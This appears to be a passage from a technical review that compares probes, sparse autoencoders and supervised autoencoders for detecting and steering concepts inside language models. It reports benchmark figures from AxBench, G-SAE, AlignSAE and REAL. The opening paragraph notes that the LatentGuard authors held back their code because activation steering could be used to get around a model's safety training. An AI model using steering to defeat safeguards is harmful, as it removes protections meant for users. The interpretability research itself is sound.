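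The LatentGuard paper also warns that someone could use the same control to suppress legitimate content or get around a model's safety training, and gives this as the reason for not releasing the code or models. The decision is understandable, but it means outsiders can't check how the losses were scaled, how the edit for each prompt was chosen, or what effect the reconstruction has without an edit.

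## How the method compares with probes and supervised sparse autoencoders

The labels used to train LatentGuard are also enough to train linear probes or derive steering vectors, which need far less compute than an autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders trained with labels are closer alternatives because they also reconstruct the activation and reserve a coordinate for each label.

### Linear probes and differences of means

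A linear probe and a difference of means each give one direction per label. The dot product of an activation with the direction gives a score for the label, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation steers the model.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning and prompting on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from a public list of sparse autoencoder feature descriptions, so the sparse autoencoder should have had a feature for every concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Some test examples were deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense.

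The steering test used ten everyday instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths. Half the instructions were used to choose the strength and the other half to compute the score. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

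These are the averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
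| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with labels used to choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Answers steered by difference of means scored 0.239 on average. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at most 24% of these answers passed all three criteria. Linear probes detected concepts as well as difference of means did, but at most 10% of the answers they steered passed all three.

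A direction can be good for reading and worse for steering. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two entries, $(y+n,\ n)$, where $y$ is +1 for French and −1 for English, and $n$ is the sentence's length on some scale. If length has the same distribution in both languages, the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Adding it to the English activation $(-1+n,\ n)$ gives $(1+n,\ n)$, the activation of a French sentence of the same length.

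The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel out the length, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Adding this direction to the same English activation gives $(n,\ n-1)$, the activation of a French sentence with length $n-1$, so the edit changes the length as well as the language.

ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction, but it trains that direction by steering with it, adding it to the model's activations and adjusting it to make example texts containing the concept more likely. A supervised variational autoencoder normally isn't trained on how steering affects the model's outputs, and ReFT-r1's results suggest that this is a disadvantage. But training on outputs also makes parasite features more likely. ReFT-r1 did worse on the larger model, where it scored 0.40 at the later layer, compared with 1.07 for prompting.

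### Can labels rescue an ordinary sparse autoencoder?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated how well sparse autoencoders work. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and used the users' tags, such as "baseball", as labels. They counted a feature as predicting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

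On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored about 0.6 on that model. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so a shared strength probably doesn't explain the gap.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies test different things. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the features and tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their tags were also simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting improved with them too. Their result shows that some sparse autoencoder features steer well when correctly labelled. Someone who has already chosen the labels has the same task as in AxBench, where using labels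 to choose the feature improved detection but not steering.

### G-SAE

Härle and colleagues designed G-SAE to create the required features during training. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, its latent $f$ has 24,576 entries, of which it selects the 2,048 largest before applying a sigmoid. The first $C$ entries each have a label, and the loss is

$$\frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\|h\|^2} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big[y_i\log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\Big]$$

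This is close to direct supervision in a variational autoencoder, but it has no KL term, so no prior pulls the labelled entries towards uncertainty. When a label applies to a whole text, every token gets that label, including tokens that come before any evidence for it. Härle and colleagues expect these errors to average out over a large training set.

The labels covered toxicity, Shakespearean versus modern English, and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. For all 26 labels, the most informative feature was the one assigned to that label in training. The average FMS@1, which measures how well one feature isolates its concept, was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

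The same results also show leakage, because the label loss created a better feature but left plenty of information about the label in other features. The toxicity feature alone was 78% accurate. The local part of its score, 0.14, implies that the next-best feature was 71% accurate, which is higher than the 69% for the best feature in the ordinary sparse autoencoder. The same calculation gives similar results for writing style and privacy.

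To steer, G-SAE adds the decoder direction $d_i$ of the labelled feature, scaled to the length of the activation:

$$h + \alpha\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|d_i\|}\,d_i$$

For an activation of length 10, $\alpha = -0.2$ adds a vector of length 2 pointing away from the concept. When steering several concepts at once, G-SAE also multiplies each vector by $f_i$ to reduce a concept or by $1-f_i$ to increase it. Reducing toxicity therefore adds only a small vector when the text is already free of it.

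The next table gives the success rates, which average a classifier's score for the intended property with a language model's rating of grammar and coherence:

| Method | Less toxic | More Shakespearean | Both | Fewer private details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
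| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE has a clear lead on style and privacy, but it is only 0.01 ahead of the difference vector on toxicity and level with it on the combined task. Härle and colleagues attribute the improvement to adjusting the steering strength according to how much of the concept is present. That can't explain the results when toxicity or style is steered alone, because the method doesn't make this adjustment for a single concept.

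SCAR and M-SCAR are closely related to G-SAE. SCAR, from 2024, introduced sparse "conditioned" autoencoders, which tie chosen features to labels. M-SCAR, from *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, extends SCAR to several attributes at once. The paper reports that M-SCAR reduced toxicity and increased Shakespearean style at the same time, and that it remained robust both to attackers who knew the system's internals and to those who saw only its outputs.

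### AlignSAE and the synthetic biographies

*AlignSAE* uses a more controlled task. It fine-tunes GPT-2 to memorise biographies of 1,000 invented people, each written in five versions, and to answer questions about them. Six labelled slots in the latent stand for the six question topics: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Another 100,000 features are free. With activations of 768 entries, the encoder and decoder have about 154 million weights, more than GPT-2 itself.

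The two training stages last 50 epochs for reconstruction and 100 for the full loss. The penalty on correlations between the slots and the free features is

$$\|\text{corr}(z_c, z_r)\|_F^2$$

It misses nonlinear copies of the labels.

Another loss measures how well a small classifier can predict the answer from the six slots alone. This works against clean slots because it favors slots that encode the answer as well as the kind of question. For a question about someone's university, the six numbers have to identify one university out of 341.

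*AlignSAE* reports a perfect match between training questions and slots at layer 6. It also measures how many features each kind of question effectively uses, based on how the average activation is distributed across features. This number was about 1 at most layers, compared with hundreds or thousands for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. However, a number near 1 doesn't rule out leakage into the free features. If a slot has an activation of 100 and 50 free features have 0.02 each, the effective number is only 1.1, even if those 50 features identify the kind of question perfectly.

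The test of control is more informative. For example, the model is asked for a person's work city while the researchers add the decoder direction for "employer". The swap succeeds only if the model names that same person's employer. At layer 6 the results depended strongly on the strength:

| Strength | Successful swaps | Right kind of answer, including successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | not reported |
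| 2 | 85% | 96% |
| 10 | 23% | 87% |

The last column gives the total share of answers that were of the right kind, counting both successes and failures. Among failures alone, the share rose from 75% at strength 2 to 83% at strength 10, which *AlignSAE* takes as a sign that stronger edits select the right kind of answer more reliably. But there were many more failures at strength 10, so the total share fell.

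One advantage of the synthetic task is that each person has exactly one correct answer to each question, so nobody has to judge whether an edit worked. The people are also invented, so the model can only have learned the answers from the biographies. A successful swap therefore shows that the edit changed which stored fact the model retrieved.

But this is an easy setting for separating factors, because the six kinds of question exclude each other, each can be identified from its wording, and the model was fine-tuned on the same kinds of question. Sentiment and harmfulness, by contrast, can be partial or ambiguous and can occur together with many other properties. The results also don't show that an autoencoder is necessary. Adding the difference between the average activations for employer questions and work-city questions might produce the same swaps, and it would be the first baseline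 to try.

### REAL and other structured maps

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a supervised autoencoder to decide where to steer. It trains a separate autoencoder on each attention head, using labels for whether an answer shows the target behaviour, such as truthfulness. The best configuration splits the encoder's output into eight segments. Quantisation replaces each with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, so the latent is a list of eight code numbers and can hold at most 40 bits.

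A contrastive loss pulls together the latents of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Because this loss applies to the whole latent, no particular segment represents truthfulness. Two small sequence models then learn which lists of codes are typical of truthful and untruthful answers. The head gets a high score if the difference between the two models' log-probabilities separates the classes well on validation data.

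The steering itself doesn't use the decoder. It adds a difference of means to each of the highest-scoring heads, with a strength proportional to the head's score. The main comparison is with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds the same kind of vector but chooses the heads with linear probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the percentages of questions where the model preferred the true answer were:

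| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

Zhan and colleagues highlight an 81.5% improvement over ITI on the Qwen model. Most of that is because ITI made the model much worse, and the improvement over no steering is about 10%.

The autoencoder's scores seem to help at least as much in setting the strengths as in choosing the heads. With 48 heads and each method at its best strength, ITI scored 35.2 on Llama2-7B-Chat, REAL's heads with equal strengths scored 38.1, and REAL with strengths proportional to the autoencoder's scores reached 42.8. At two of the seven strengths, REAL's heads with equal strengths did no better or barely better than ITI's. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or roughly 14 hours for the model's 1,024 heads if they are trained one at a time.

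TruthX (2024) is closer in structure to a supervised variational autoencoder. It maps activations into two latent spaces, one for meaning and one for truthfulness, and edits the second. In the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, TruthX scored 31.5 on Llama2-7B-Chat, slightly below ITI.

The earlier paper *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) used an invertible network to map the activations of image models to separate factors, learning from pairs of images that share a factor. Because the network is invertible, mapping an unedited latent back returns the original activation with no reconstruction error. But the latent must have as many entries as the activation, so it can't discard any information.

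### What a supervised variational autoencoder adds

The methods differ in what they need and in what they can change:

| Method | Labels | Reconstructs the activation? | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or difference of means | Yes or no for each example | No | A fixed vector |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | None for training, some for choosing features | Yes | A fixed vector |
| G-SAE | Several per text or token | Yes | A fixed vector, with a variable strength for several concepts |
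| *AlignSAE* | One kind of question per example, and the answer | Yes | A fixed vector |
| REAL | One behaviour, yes or no | Yes, but the edit doesn't use it | A fixed vector for each chosen head |
| Supervised variational autoencoder | Several per example | Yes | Can depend on the other coordinates |

If the decoder is linear, a supervised autoencoder for one label can end up with the same edit as difference of means. Let $w_1$ be the decoder direction for the language coordinate, and let $W_r$ hold the directions for the free coordinates. If reconstruction is correct on average in each language, then

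$$\bar h_F-\bar h_E = (\bar z_{1,F}-\bar z_{1,E})\,w_1 + W_r\,(\bar z_{r,F}-\bar z_{r,E})$$

where the bars are averages over French ($F$) and English ($E$) sentences. When separation succeeds, the free coordinates have the same average in both languages and the last term is zero. Moving $z_1$ from its English average to its French average then adds exactly the difference of means.

With several labels, a linear autoencoder can do better than a plain difference of means. In the collection of 1,000 film reviews, 80% of the French reviews were positive but 20% of the English ones were. The difference between the French and English means therefore includes 60% of the difference between positive and negative reviews. A sentiment coordinate can account for that part, leaving $z_1$ to represent language. But one could also do this without an autoencoder, by computing the difference between French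 and English separately for positive and negative reviews and averaging the two results.

The advantage of a nonlinear decoder is that its edits can differ between positive and negative reviews. To check whether this is needed before training, we can compute the French-minus-English difference in the language model's activations separately for positive and negative reviews, then compare the two. Even two random halves of the positive reviews will give slightly different vectors, so the similarity between those vectors shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

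The probabilistic code gives each coordinate a standard deviation, which could show users when the encoding of an input is uncertain. With a label-dependent prior, the code also allows several edits towards the same label. Neither use requires noise during steering. None of the studies in this comparison tests whether the standard deviations are accurate on language-model activations. Sampling also made reconstruction worse in sparse autoencoders.

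Supervised variational autoencoders produce graded values, but probe scores and G-SAE features are graded too. Designs such as the characteristic-capturing variational autoencoder give more detail about each label because they use several coordinates for it.

None of these studies compares its method directly with a supervised variational autoencoder, and Shu and colleagues did not test LatentGuard against any other steering method. A useful comparison would test four methods on the same labels and layer, trying the same number of settings for each: a difference of means computed within groups, a supervised autoencoder with a linear decoder, one with a nonlinear decoder but no noise, and the full variational model. Each method adds one component to the previous one, so the results would show which components help.

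### Choosing a method

Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to start with the simplest method that could do the job:

1. To detect a property, train a linear probe. An autoencoder is unnecessary unless the user also needs to edit or reconstruct activations.
2. To change what a model writes, try a prompt first and then fine-tuning. They did better than nearly all the internal edits in AxBench, although a prompt reveals little about how the model works.
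3. To steer one property from inside the model, use a difference of means. If the labels are correlated, compute it within groups. If it is too weak, ReFT-r1 is worth trying with the same examples.
4. If steering works at some heads or layers but not others, use validation data to choose among them. REAL is an option when linear probes choose badly.
5. To look for properties that nobody has labelled, use an ordinary sparse autoencoder. To reserve features for a few known labels as well, use G-SAE or *AlignSAE*, and test the free features for copies of the labels.
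6. Use a supervised variational autoencoder when the right edit depends on context, or when the user wants to vary the kind or degree of a property. There should be enough examples of each combination of labels to train the decoder, and the edits should beat a difference of means on new text.
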